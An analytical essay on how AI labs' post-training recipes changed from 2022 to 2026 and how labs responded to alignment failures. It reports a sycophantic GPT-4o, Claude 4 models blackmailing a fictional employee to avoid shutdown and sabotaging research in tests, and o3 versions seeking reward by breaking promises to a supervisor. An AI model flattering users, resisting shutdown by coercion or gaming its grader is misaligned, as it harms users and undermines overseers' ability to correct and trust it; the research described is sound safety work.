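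Labs have also built ways to measure what users like. OpenAI has shown some ChatGPT users two answers and asked which they prefer, and many products have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Lambert notes that a company may use the results to train later models or only to compare existing ones. A lab can run the same tests on a model trained by any method, so the tests remain usable if the lab changes methods.

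Relying on user tests to approve new models could itself slow a lab's move to other methods. Intel's rule for allocating factory capacity favoured the products that earned more, so it helped the company leave memory chips only because processors already did. A lab that approves models based on user tests will similarly favour methods that please users. In 2025, a flattering version of GPT-4o did well in such tests. A training method that made a model more willing to correct its users could do worse in them, and so be rejected even if adopting it took no extra money or work.

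### Does reuse free a lab to change?

Reusing old assets makes some changes cheaper than others, which can influence which method a lab ends up using. Suppose, with invented numbers, that verifiable rewards would bring a lab a gain of 50 and cost only 10 to adopt, because its software already fits them. A very different method would bring 90 but cost 60. The lab would choose verifiable rewards, for a net gain of 40 rather than 30. A new lab that had to pay 60 for either method would choose the very different one. Once the established lab has adopted verifiable rewards, switching would add only 40 for a cost of 60, so it keeps them. Its early investment has determined which method it uses, even though it made no mistake at any point.

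Ai2 made something like the first of these choices. In January 2025 the Chinese lab DeepSeek released R1, a model whose training centred on large-scale reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Lambert, who worked on Ai2's Olmo 3, told Timbers that the team added reasoning to its existing recipe rather than rebuilding R1's. This was simpler, but in his opinion it left less room for later improvement. He attributed the choice largely to the institute's limited capacity to organise more complex work, and he wasn't sure that R1's approach would have helped models as small as Olmo 3. The existing recipe clearly influenced the choice, though it may well have been the right one.

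The parts of a training recipe also have to fit together. NVIDIA found that straightforward distillation could not effectively combine specialist models whose training had differed substantially. Lambert says a working recipe is easy to adjust piece by piece but hard to rebuild from scratch, and he expects the current form to last for years.

Some researchers doubt that better rewards will be enough. Joelle Pineau, chief AI officer at Cohere, told The Verge that reinforcement learning needs a single measure of success and copes badly with conflicting values, so "we may need a very different paradigm". Labs have responded by paying for increasingly detailed rubrics. This is consistent with their investments keeping them within reward-driven training, but they also had a good reason to continue because reinforcement learning had recently produced large gains in mathematics and coding.

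Researchers and computing time are probably bigger obstacles to trying another method than software is. A lab could test document training or debate between models with most of the tools it already has. Document training needs synthetic texts, which the lab's models can write, and the ordinary next-word training that the lab already does. Debate, a form of scalable oversight, can use the existing reinforcement-learning loop, with the judge's verdict as the score.

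## How quickly published training recipes changed from 2022 to 2026

If labs can reuse most of their software, some changes of method should happen quickly. Published training recipes offer a rough check on this. In *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, Lambert and Timbers (2026) traced the main recipes from InstructGPT onward and concluded that they changed more in the year to June 2026 than in the three years before it. In the table, "imitation" means training a model to reproduce example answers, as in the first step of InstructGPT.

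| Date | Model and developer | Stages after pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | InstructGPT, OpenAI | Imitation, reward model, PPO |
| July 2023 | Llama 2, Meta | Imitation, then several rounds of selecting the best answers and PPO |
| July 2024 | Llama 3, Meta | Six rounds of selecting the best answers, imitation and direct preference optimization |
| November 2024 | Tülu 3, Ai2 | Imitation, direct preference optimization, verifiable rewards |
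| January 2025 | R1, DeepSeek | Imitation, large-scale verifiable rewards, imitation of the best results, final reinforcement learning |
| November 2025 | Olmo 3 Think, Ai2 | Imitation, direct preference optimization, verifiable rewards |
| December 2025 | MiMo-V2-Flash, Xiaomi | Imitation, specialist models, merging by distillation |
| April 2026 | V4, DeepSeek | More than ten specialists, merging by distillation |
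| June 2026 | Nemotron 3 Ultra, NVIDIA | Imitation, verifiable rewards, two rounds of specialists and merging |

### Direct preference optimization

Llama 2's training recipe stayed close to InstructGPT's, but Meta ran the reinforcement learning over several rounds and trained two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. Meta also added rejection sampling, in which the model generates several answers to a prompt and is then trained on the one the reward model scores highest.

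A year later, Meta trained Llama 3 without a reinforcement learning stage. It kept a reward model to select answers but replaced PPO with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model directly on preference comparisons. Rafael Rafailov and colleagues had introduced DPO in 2023.

It works because of a property of the InstructGPT objective, which was a reward minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Whatever the reward is, the model that maximises this objective satisfies

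r(x, y) = β · log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] + c(x),

where c(x) is the same for every answer to prompt x. A model's own probabilities therefore imply a score for each answer. Only differences between scores affect the predicted choice, so c(x) cancels, and the formula for predicting a judge's choice becomes

P(A preferred to B) = σ(β · log[π(A | x) / π₀(A | x)] − β · log[π(B | x) / π₀(B | x)]).

Training adjusts the model itself to fit the judges' choices, whereas InstructGPT's second step fitted a separate reward model to them. Suppose β is 0.5 and a judge preferred A to B. Before training, π equals π₀, so the formula gives a 50% chance that the judge prefers A, and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the model's probability of producing A and halves its probability of producing B, the predicted chance rises to 67% and the loss falls to 0.41.

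Meta had changed its algorithm within a year, but it still trained on preferences.

### Verifiable rewards

Training for Ai2's Tülu 3 ended with a stage that its developers named reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, Lambert gives the example of a prompt asking for the sum of all prime numbers below 20. A program extracts the model's final answer and returns 1 if it is 77 and 0 otherwise. Researchers had trained language models on correct answers since 2022, but not at the scale that followed.

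DeepSeek's R1 made this kind of training the main stage. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) describes an experimental version, R1-Zero, that skipped imitation. DeepSeek rewarded it for correct answers and for putting its reasoning between markers. It became good at reasoning, but its output was hard to read and mixed languages, so DeepSeek alternated imitation and reinforcement learning to train R1.

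Training on questions without a checkable answer still required a judge. A month before R1, the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) described using the model itself to judge answers to open-ended questions, with several votes on each. Using six votes raised the model's score on a test of judging ability from 87.0 to 89.6. This was still preference-feedback training, with an AI judge. According to Lambert, reasoning models in general are still trained with a large amount of RLHF.

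### Merging specialist models

By late 2025, labs wanted a single model that could do mathematics, write software, search the web and handle office work. Training for all of these at once was expensive, and improving one skill could weaken another. For V3.2, released in December 2025, DeepSeek trained six specialists separately, had a general model imitate their answers, and then trained that model in a final round of reinforcement learning.

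Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, released the same month, introduced multi-teacher distillation, in which specialist models score the general model's own answers. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes merging twelve specialists this way. It explains that imitating specialists' answers, unlike this method, gives a model no guidance on the situations its own mistakes lead to.

The results are good but uneven. In the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), merging raised the general model's score on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, from 89.3 to 94.1, slightly above the best specialist's 93.9. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, its score rose only from 42.5 to 45.4, below the best specialist's 51.7. Its creative writing score fell from 90.1 to 86.2.

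*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) measures how much of each specialist's advantage the general model gained:

recovery = (final score − starting score) / (specialist's score − starting score).

On BrowseComp this was (44.4 − 31.0) / (51.0 − 31.0), or 67%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, it was only 17%. NVIDIA's researchers suggest that distillation works best when the general model already sometimes produces the right kind of reasoning, because the specialist can only score what the general model writes.

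Merging could make later changes of method easier, since a lab can add or replace one specialist, for instance to try a new alignment method, without rebuilding the rest of the recipe. This benefit is limited by the difficulty NVIDIA had in combining specialists with different training histories. Its researchers partly overcame that difficulty by first training the general model briefly on examples from the specialist's training data. With this step, the general model recovered 86% of the specialist's advantage on a test of office work, compared with 31% without it. The step made almost no difference on Humanity's Last Exam.

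### What became of InstructGPT's components

In the June 2026 Interconnects discussion, Lambert said the field had moved on from almost all the canonical pieces of InstructGPT in four years, as far as public information shows.

| InstructGPT in 2022 | Published recipes by 2026 |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations written by people | Mostly answers written by other models or by the lab's own specialists |
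| Comparisons made by people | Partly replaced by pairs that developers build from models' answers, though NVIDIA still collects human preferences |
| A reward model that returns one number | Automatic checks where possible, and elsewhere AI judges that reason about answers or grade them against a rubric |
| PPO | DPO for a time, then mostly methods that score several answers to a prompt relative to one another |
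| A penalty for drifting from the starting model | Often dropped for mathematics, but returning for long agent tasks |
| One model trained through every step | Often several specialists merged into one model |

Lambert is right about the components, since labs have changed both their algorithms and their source of rewards. The overall procedure has changed less. Nearly all these recipes still begin with imitation and then train the model to earn higher rewards.

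The old procedure, RLHF, also remains part of some of the new recipes. NVIDIA trained the chat specialist for Nemotron 3 Ultra with repeated rounds of RLHF. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (October 2026) describes an alignment specialist trained mainly by RLHF on newly collected preference data.

NVIDIA's researchers found that larger models increasingly exploited weaknesses in the reward model, so they built a larger reward model with more training data. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), which covers an earlier NVIDIA model, provides evidence that this would help. Its reward models got better at picking the preferred answer as their size increased from 7 billion to 72 billion parameters, and the larger ones were less affected by style. There was therefore a technical reason to put more resources into the failing method, although the decision could also be read as escalation of commitment. It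 is unknown how long larger reward models will keep solving the problem, since the models they judge are getting larger too.

### Why Olmo 3 kept an older recipe

Ai2 used the Tülu 3 recipe for OLMo 2 soon after developing it. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) says OLMo 2 incorporated Tülu 3's best practices, and Lambert told Timbers that the team "just applied the recipe". Ai2 kept the same three stages for Olmo 3, even though R1 had appeared ten months earlier.

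Besides the institute's limited capacity for complex work, Lambert noted that its organisation chart had hardly changed since Tülu 3. Without a major reorganisation, Olmo 3 was "kind of stuck in this". A recipe with many specialists suits a large company, where a separate team can build each one. Lambert considers a lab's organisation a strong influence on its recipe, though papers rarely mention it.

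Lambert's account is the closest the published record comes to an insider saying that a lab was stuck with its recipe. However, Ai2 was held back because it lacked the people to run something more complicated, which is a switching cost. Lambert did not mention money already spent or attachment to preference training.

The older recipe also kept producing gains. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that the model improved at every stage and that DPO extended its reasoning beyond what imitation alone achieved. They built the preference pairs by contrasting answers from stronger and weaker models, without human comparisons. Their best model, Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, scored 78.1 on AIME 2025, compared with 70.9 for Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B, but Qwen led 90.2 to 83.3 on a coding test. The two models differ in much besides their recipes, but these results don't suggest that keeping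 the older recipe hurt Ai2's model much.

### How long the changes took

Most dates in the next table come from Lambert's *The Rise of Reasoning Models*. V4's release date comes from DeepSeek's model card (2026).

| Earlier model | Later model | Time between releases |
|---|---|---|
| o1, OpenAI, September 2024 | R1, DeepSeek, 20 January 2025 | About 4 months |
| R1 | Qwen 3, Alibaba, 29 April 2025 | 3 months |
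| R1 | Magistral, Mistral, 10 June 2025 | Nearly 5 months |
| R1 | Olmo 3 Think, Ai2, 20 November 2025 | 10 months |
| R1 | MAI-Thinking-1, Microsoft, June 2026 | About 17 months |
| MiMo-V2-Flash, Xiaomi, 16 December 2025 | V4, DeepSeek, 24 April 2026 | 4 months |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | Nemotron 3 Ultra, NVIDIA, June 2026 | About 6 months |

These gaps include the time a lab spent training a model as well as the time it spent deciding. The 32-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 Think took about 56 days from the start of training to evaluation, including about nine days for the stages after pretraining. The gaps can also leave out earlier work, since a lab may have been developing a method before a rival released it.

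Timbers thought that about nine months was "not bad" for Ai2 to produce a model, but Lambert thought it was slow for a team that had only updated its existing recipe.

DeepSeek is a useful comparison because it had no reason to resist its own idea of training specialist models and combining them. Timbers recalled that the company suggested this in a revision of its V3 paper, which he dated to around March 2025. DeepSeek's first documented use of the method was in V3.2, about nine months later, so ten months at a smaller institute looks ordinary. NVIDIA moved faster, going from a sequence of reinforcement learning stages in Nemotron 3 Super in March 2026 to merged specialists in Ultra in June.

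### Did the heaviest early investors switch last?

OpenAI was an early leader in preference feedback, having developed InstructGPT and built ChatGPT on the same approach. It also led early use of verifiable rewards, the method that displaced preference feedback from the centre of training. Lambert names OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 as the first models to use verifiable rewards successfully at scale, and o1 came first. If early and heavy investment in preference feedback slowed labs down, OpenAI should have been among the last to adopt a new method.

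The newer labs do not show a clear pattern. DeepSeek, founded in 2023, followed OpenAI within about four months. The slowest release in the table came from Microsoft, a large, established company. Its recipe for MAI-Thinking-1 combined three broad specialists through imitation and then added more reinforcement learning, which made it closer to R1 than to the 2026 recipes. Lambert attributes this simple approach to the difficulty of getting a new team started. Timbers called it a good choice because he had seen recipes collapse when teams changed too much at once. A different part of Microsoft had already released a small reasoning model, Phi-4 Reasoning, in April 2025. The 17-month gap is therefore better explained by a new team's inexperience than by an old team's attachment to its methods.

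OpenAI's case disproves the rule that the heaviest investors always switch last, but it can't rule out a weaker tendency. OpenAI had more money and researchers than most of its rivals, which could explain both its early investment and its early switch. Its past commitments might still have made it slower than an equally rich lab without them, but no such lab exists for comparison.

The other reason is that OpenAI did not have to give anything up, since a recipe can include both kinds of reward. Lock-in should be weakest when a change still leaves the preference team with work to do. A method that made that team unnecessary would be a harder test.

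### Did some labs drop preference training too early?

Labs can also abandon a method too soon. Timbers pointed to Nemotron 3 Super, which NVIDIA finished training with a traditional RLHF stage after most developers had stopped using one. He said NVIDIA saw "pretty massive gains" from it, and he suspected that some recipe changes had been driven more by fashion than by careful tests of each stage.

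*Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes this stage in detail, but the description doesn't include scores from before and after it. *Nemotron-Cascade* reports before-and-after scores for an RLHF stage in a different NVIDIA model. These are the scores for that model's 8-billion-parameter reasoning version.

| Test | What it covers | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArenaHard | Quality of answers to difficult user requests, scored by an AI judge | 71.7 | 89.9 |
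| LiveCodeBench v6 | Programming problems | 56.7 | 67.3 |
| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 71.6 | 75.1 |
| IFEval | Exact instructions, such as a word limit | 66.3 | 45.5 |

The programming gain is surprising because the researchers had removed mathematics and competitive programming prompts from this stage. They think RLHF helped by making the model less repetitive and long-winded, which let it fit more useful reasoning into a limited length. The large drop on exact instructions probably happened because the training prompts overlapped with the kind of request in the test and because the reward model gave more weight to qualities that people like than to strict compliance.

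The researchers repaired much of this damage by combining the two kinds of reward. An answer that breaks the instructions gets 0. An answer that follows them gets

1 + σ(z),

where z is its reward-model score relative to the other answers to the same prompt, in standard deviations. Suppose the prompt asks for a summary of no more than 300 words. A poor summary of 250 words with z = −1 gets 1.27, and a good one with z = 1 gets 1.73. An excellent summary of 320 words gets nothing. Using the automatic check alone would have given both short summaries the same score, and in early experiments it made the model's answers worse by human standards.

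These results only partly support Timbers's suspicion. They show that preference training can still bring large gains, but they come from one fairly small model, and a lab with a different recipe might gain much less. Lambert has a more charitable explanation for why labs dropped DPO. DPO is good at fixing the minor flaws left by imitating other companies' models. Labs that produce example answers with their own models have fewer of these flaws, so they may have dropped DPO because they no longer needed it.

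Some recipes still include DPO. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists a DPO stage after reinforcement learning in Apertus 1.5. *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026) describes using DPO, which was developed for preference data, with answers sorted by correctness instead.

If some labs followed fashion and dropped preference training too early, that would be evidence against the idea that they are attached to it. It would still be a kind of path dependence, but not one caused by sunk costs. Labs would be choosing methods because others had chosen them, much as adopters do in Arthur's model.

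### Whether alignment training changed as fast

The published record is least complete for the most important labs. OpenAI released o1 without a recipe as detailed as those for Llama 3 or Olmo 3, so outsiders can tell when it changed methods but not how much preference training it kept. Even detailed papers can be misleading. The published recipe for Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, does not mention multi-teacher distillation, but Lambert warned that labs may be more alike than their papers suggest.

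Verifiable rewards also had an unusual advantage, because they improved, and still improve, the abilities that labs were competing to sell. In *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026), training on a single set of software tasks raised the model's score on a coding benchmark from 86.9% to 92.1%. Like Intel's processors, verifiable rewards already did better on the measure that mattered to the company. The speed at which labs adopted them is therefore a poor guide to how quickly a lab would adopt a safety method without such gains.

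Some of the change reached safety training. For Nemotron 3 Ultra, NVIDIA trained a specialist model to resist instructions hidden in documents that an agent reads, such as a support ticket containing an instruction to delete data. A program checked whether the agent had carried out the attacker's instruction, so this training didn't need a judge. NVIDIA also rewarded the model for declining to answer when it was unsure, and its score on a test of avoiding made-up answers rose from 4.8 after imitation training to 78.7 in the final model.

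Both of these behaviours are fairly easy to check. For helpfulness and safety in open-ended conversation, Xiaomi used an AI judge with detailed rubrics, and NVIDIA used reward models trained on preferences. These judges are newer than InstructGPT's, but a model can still learn to exploit them. Published recipes have changed fastest where a program can check the answer, but critics of preference feedback worry most about work that neither a program nor a person can check.

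## How labs responded when preference feedback failed

How a lab responds when its existing training goes wrong is a more direct test of lock-in than whether it takes an opportunity to improve its coding scores by adopting verifiable rewards. Two labs have published detailed accounts of such failures. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users. The next month Anthropic released its Claude 4 models, which would sometimes blackmail people in fictional tests.

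| | GPT-4o | Claude 4 |
|---|---|---|
| How the lab found the failure | Monitoring of usage and feedback after release | An alignment assessment during training, then fictional dilemmas |
| Time to the first repair | 3 days | About 4 months, in later models |
| What changed | The tests and rules for approving a release, and the use of user feedback | The alignment data, including new kinds of training |
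| What stayed | Reinforcement learning on several rewards | Reinforcement learning, with more varied tasks |

Both accounts come from the companies themselves, which chose what to disclose and had reason to present their responses as thorough.

### The flattering version of GPT-4o

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is the fuller of OpenAI's two explanations. OpenAI trained each GPT-4o update on example answers, then used reinforcement learning with several separately weighted reward signals for qualities such as correctness, safety and helpfulness. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The resulting model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

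An invented example shows how one extra signal can have this effect. An honest answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.4 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user ratings have weight w, the totals are

honest: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.4w

flattering: 0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w.

The honest answer scores higher than the flattering one at a weight of 20% (0.72 to 0.66), but lower at 40% (0.64 to 0.72). Above about 29%, the flattering answer scores higher, so training makes the model more flattering.

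Before the release, OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users and looked at their ratings, their choices between pairs of answers, and how much they used it. In the example, a test based on user ratings would favour the flattering answer by 0.9 to 0.4. The test measures the same approval that distorted the training, so the fault looks like an improvement. Adding more users would reduce random error but not this bias, because every user shares the same tendency to like flattery.

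Only a measure that did not depend on users' immediate approval could have caught the problem. OpenAI's expert testers provided one. Some said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but some were more worried about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for a while, but OpenAI had no launch test for it. The company released the model because the users who tried it liked it, and later said this was "the wrong call".

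The release began on Thursday, April 24. By Sunday OpenAI could see something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began returning users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. This quick response is weak evidence that OpenAI was willing to change its methods, because going back to a finished model takes very little work.

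The later repairs are more informative. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. In a fuller explanation, it said that behaviour problems could now block a release even if user tests looked good. It also promised tests for sycophancy, more attention to hands-on testing, and an optional trial phase for some updates. OpenAI did not say in either statement that it would stop training on user ratings. Long-term satisfaction is probably a better target than a thumbs-up, but it is still a form of approval, and someone could be satisfied for months with a model that supports a false belief.

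OpenAI had reasonable grounds for keeping the approach. It said its primary reward had restrained sycophancy until other changes weakened that reward's influence, which suggested that the problem was the mixture of rewards rather than rewards in general. Rebalancing the mixture took little effort, and OpenAI had no proven replacement.

The post *OpenAI’s myopia just keeps causing alignment problems* is harsher. It counts GPT-4o as the first of three separate failures in OpenAI's alignment training, and blames the model for contributing to users' delusions and suicides even after the rollback. The author describes the post as the furious work of one afternoon, and outsiders cannot easily establish a link between a model and a user's crisis. But if the criticism is right, the version OpenAI restored had a milder form of the same fault, and a better launch test would not have been enough.

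The repairs also leave room for reinterpretation, which weakens a stopping rule. A sycophancy test with a fixed pass mark would prevent this, but a promise to take testers' impressions seriously leaves the decision to people who may want to release the model.

### What was missing from Claude 4's training

Anthropic's preference feedback had a gap in coverage. Claude 4 was the first model family that the company assessed for alignment during training. In the best-known test, the model reads a fictional company's email and discovers that an employee is about to shut it down and is having an affair. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him up to 96% of the time. Models from other developers also misbehaved in similar tests.

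In *Teaching Claude Why*, the longer research report, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded that such behaviour persisted mostly because Anthropic had failed to train it away, rather than because the company had accidentally rewarded it. The vast majority of the alignment data for Claude 4 was ordinary RLHF data from chats, in which the model never used software tools. Training on this data had worked for chat assistants, but the results did not carry over to a model that could send emails by itself.

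Two observations support this explanation. When Anthropic ran a reduced version of its alignment training on a smaller model, misconduct fell only slightly and then levelled off. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved better in one test when the AI in the scenario was named Claude than when it had another name. Kutasov and colleagues think the model treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story when the situation was unfamiliar, and fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave in stories.

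They then compared several kinds of repair on Sonnet 4. The rates in the table are averages over three tests, in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. A token is a word or part of a word.

| Additional training data | Approximate size | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the model behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
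| Similar dilemmas in which it also reasons about its values | 29 million tokens | 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | 1% |

The second row is surprising because every example showed the model refusing to do almost exactly what the tests tempted it to do. To get the better examples in the third row, the researchers had the model write its answers with extra instructions, such as to be open about its reasoning and respect established rules. They removed these instructions before training, so the model learned to reason this way without them.

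Anthropic also tried selecting the examples with its preference model, the reward model it used for RLHF. This worked even worse than selection by another AI judge, which had produced the 15%. Kutasov and colleagues believe that the preference model, like Claude itself, was poor at judging how an AI should behave in such situations. As with GPT-4o's user tests, the lab's check had the same blind spot as the training. If Anthropic had relied on its existing preference model to fix the problem, its earlier investment would have slowed the repair even if no one was attached to that model.

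The advice data worked best for its size. In these examples, a person has the dilemma and the model only gives advice. In one, a security specialist for a power grid wonders whether to let automated defences act more often without human approval. The model declines to name a threshold and suggests involving operations staff, executives and possibly regulators in the decision. The most important step in producing the data was having Claude rewrite each answer to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's long description of the values and character it wants Claude to have. Without this rewriting, misconduct was 19% instead of about 1%. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) explains that the constitution has a large role in Anthropic's training generally.

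A model can learn to pass a particular kind of test without changing how it behaves elsewhere. The advice data looks very unlike the tests, so good test results after training on it are better evidence of a general improvement. The model trained on advice also did better than the others on a broader assessment of misaligned behaviour.

### Document training at Anthropic

Document training departs further from training on rated answers. Anthropic had Claude write many texts about the constitution and about AIs that follow it, in forms that resembled ordinary pretraining material, such as blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts. It added fictional stories in which AIs behave admirably. The researchers trained a model on these texts, then gave it a small amount of ordinary chat training. With a large set of documents that emphasised positive stories, the blackmail rate fell from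 65% to 19%.

That starting rate is much higher than the 22% in the earlier experiments because the tests and models were different, so the two results do not show which method is stronger. Adding more documents helped up to about 350 million tokens, the largest amount the researchers tried. Documents also taught the content of the constitution better than questions and answers containing the same information. The researchers suggest that models are used to learning facts from documents, and that chats mainly teach them how to use those facts.

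The stories did not need to mention blackmail. Many described ordinary difficult conversations, with a narrator explaining how the AI thought about them. Adding about 12,000 such stories to the other documents reduced misconduct by a factor of 1.3 to 3. Kutasov and colleagues do not know whether the emphasis on psychological health mattered, or whether any stories about kind AIs would have worked.

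The improvement from document training lasted through later reinforcement learning. However, the researchers used only tasks designed to make the model harmless, because these were the most likely to reduce misconduct. They did not test whether the improvement would survive training that could encourage misconduct, such as coding tasks in which cheating is sometimes rewarded. Anthropic's released models went through much broader training and still did well, but they also had many other improvements, so their results cannot isolate the effect of the documents.

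### How quickly Anthropic's models changed

Anthropic's changes reached users in two steps.

| Models | Released | Change in alignment training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | Mostly chat-based RLHF data | Frequent blackmail in tests |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 | September and October 2025 | Dilemmas similar to the tests | Blackmail at or near zero |
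| Claude Opus 4.5 and later models | From November 2025 | Methods meant to teach principles, including document training | No blackmail, and better behaviour in unfamiliar situations |

Anthropic first applied a narrow patch. Sonnet 4.5 rarely blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such a patch can be risky because it removes the visible symptom and makes the underlying problem harder to detect. The six months from Claude 4 to Opus 4.5 were longer than the rollback of GPT-4o took. But Anthropic had to find the cause, try many sets of data and train new models, so its pace is comparable to that of several labs that took four to ten months to release their own versions of a rival's recipe.

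Anthropic kept using reinforcement learning and improved its older training by adding descriptions of software tools to the harmlessness tasks, although the model never needed the tools. This small change made misconduct in the tests fall faster. Kutasov and colleagues say their new methods do not replace good reinforcement learning, and they do not claim that the methods would stop a model from learning to cheat when cheating is rewarded.

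Jan Leike, who co-wrote the report, also worked on the 2017 RLHF paper and on InstructGPT, so at least one of the method's inventors helped look for other methods. But the new training, like training with verifiable rewards, supplemented the old training and did not make anyone's work redundant.

### How far document training can replace rewards

The best public test suggests that document training cannot yet fully replace reinforcement learning. If it could, keeping reinforcement learning would look like lock-in. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained open models to choose ships for trading voyages. They first trained some models on documents about dispatchers who followed a charter of rules, and others on documents about dispatchers who maximised profit. They then trained all the models on 8,192 examples of the task in which both motives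 led to the same choice.

When the two motives later conflicted, the largest model followed the one described in its training documents about 90% of the time. The researchers then replaced 2% of the examples (164) with cases that favoured the opposite motive. The model whose documents described the charter now followed it only 13% of the time, down from 90%, despite having trained on 190 million tokens of those documents. It could still recite the charter, and its answers still favoured rules over profit, so questioning it would not have revealed the change.

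Documents also only partly made up for gaps in the examples. The charter had seven rules, and the task examples covered five of them. Documents about the charter raised compliance with the other two from 19% to 53% in the largest model, but only from 26% to 37% in a smaller one.

The type of later training mattered too. In a different model, documents about the charter raised charter-following by 34 percentage points when the model learned the task from examples, but by only 8 points when it learned through reinforcement learning and answered without reasoning first. Some models that did reason quoted the charter but still chose the more profitable ship.

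Baines and colleagues caution that their procedure may differ from what the leading labs do. Choosing ships is also a much narrower task than being an assistant, and Anthropic combined its documents with carefully written examples. The two sets of results are compatible. Documents seem to help most when later training is consistent with them, and they do not correct a model whose later training rewards the wrong thing. On this evidence, it is sensible for a lab to add document training while continuing to work on its rewards.

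### Reward-seeking and the limits of better feedback

OpenAI could respond to GPT-4o by rebalancing its rewards, and Anthropic could respond to Claude 4 by covering more situations. But either repair might fail on a model that has learned to pursue the score itself. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a collaboration between OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it acts on its beliefs about what its grader rewards, whether that grader is a reward model or an automatic test.

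Reward-seeking is hard to see because a grader usually rewards what the developer wants, so a reward-seeking model behaves the same as a well-intentioned one. To tell them apart, the researchers changed the beliefs of two copies of a model by training each on about 20 million tokens of invented documents. The first copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task by any means and an OpenAI leadership that valued honesty. The second copy's documents swapped these preferences. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a coding task.

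The measure of reward-seeking is

(rate of broken promises if the grader rewards finishing) − (rate if the grader rewards honesty).

A model that followed the leadership would get a negative score. The researchers ran the test on versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a capabilities training run.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
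| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The documents needed to describe two parties with conflicting wishes. When the researchers described only one party's wishes in preliminary trials, models tended to infer that everyone else wanted the same thing. A model might then have followed the grader in order to please the user.

These versions of o3 had received no safety training, so the figures do not describe the product OpenAI released. The result on promises also comes from a single type of task. But the late versions also sided more with the grader across 14 coding tests of harmless preferences, such as which quotation marks to use, although the strength of the trend varied. Højmark and colleagues also cite signs of related behaviour in Claude Opus 4.8. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, a monitor of the model's internal activity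 found signs that it was aware of being graded, though it never mentioned this.

A reward-seeking model that correctly guesses what its grader rewards gets full marks, so training has nothing to correct. If a lab penalises the misconduct it catches, the model may learn only that graders penalise misconduct in such cases. Collecting feedback on a wider range of tasks, which would have helped with Claude 4, has the same weakness. Replacing human preferences with verifiable rewards doesn't avoid the problem either, because the grader in these experiments was already automatic.

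This failure is therefore the most likely to test whether labs are committed to rewards as such. Better graders would still help because they leave a smaller gap for the model to exploit. Inoculation prompting, which Højmark and colleagues regard as a partial remedy, might also help. Developers tell the model during training that a particular exploit is allowed, so that using it is not disobedience. But if reward-seeking kept growing through several generations of improved graders, and a lab responded only with another generation, that would look much more like escalation of commitment.

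On the public evidence, no lab has reached that point. The research dates from July 2026, and labs still have no mature alternative to adopt. OpenAI also supplied the o3 versions and helped publish an unflattering result about its own training, which a company determined to protect its method would be unlikely to do.

### OpenAI's search for new training methods

On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganised its public Model Spec around five values, including honesty and care. OpenAI said in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models must understand human intentions and values to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reported that the company has been exploring new training methods to help its models learn the values and will share results later. OpenAI also conceded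 that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the document, according to Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026).

This sounds close to Anthropic's aim of teaching a model the reasons for good behaviour. OpenAI's announcement came eleven months after Opus 4.5 and more than five months after Anthropic published its methods. Neither period is a reliable measure of OpenAI's delay, because OpenAI did not say when its exploration began. It had also described a related technique, deliberative alignment, in December 2024, which trains a model to recall written safety rules and reason about them before it answers.

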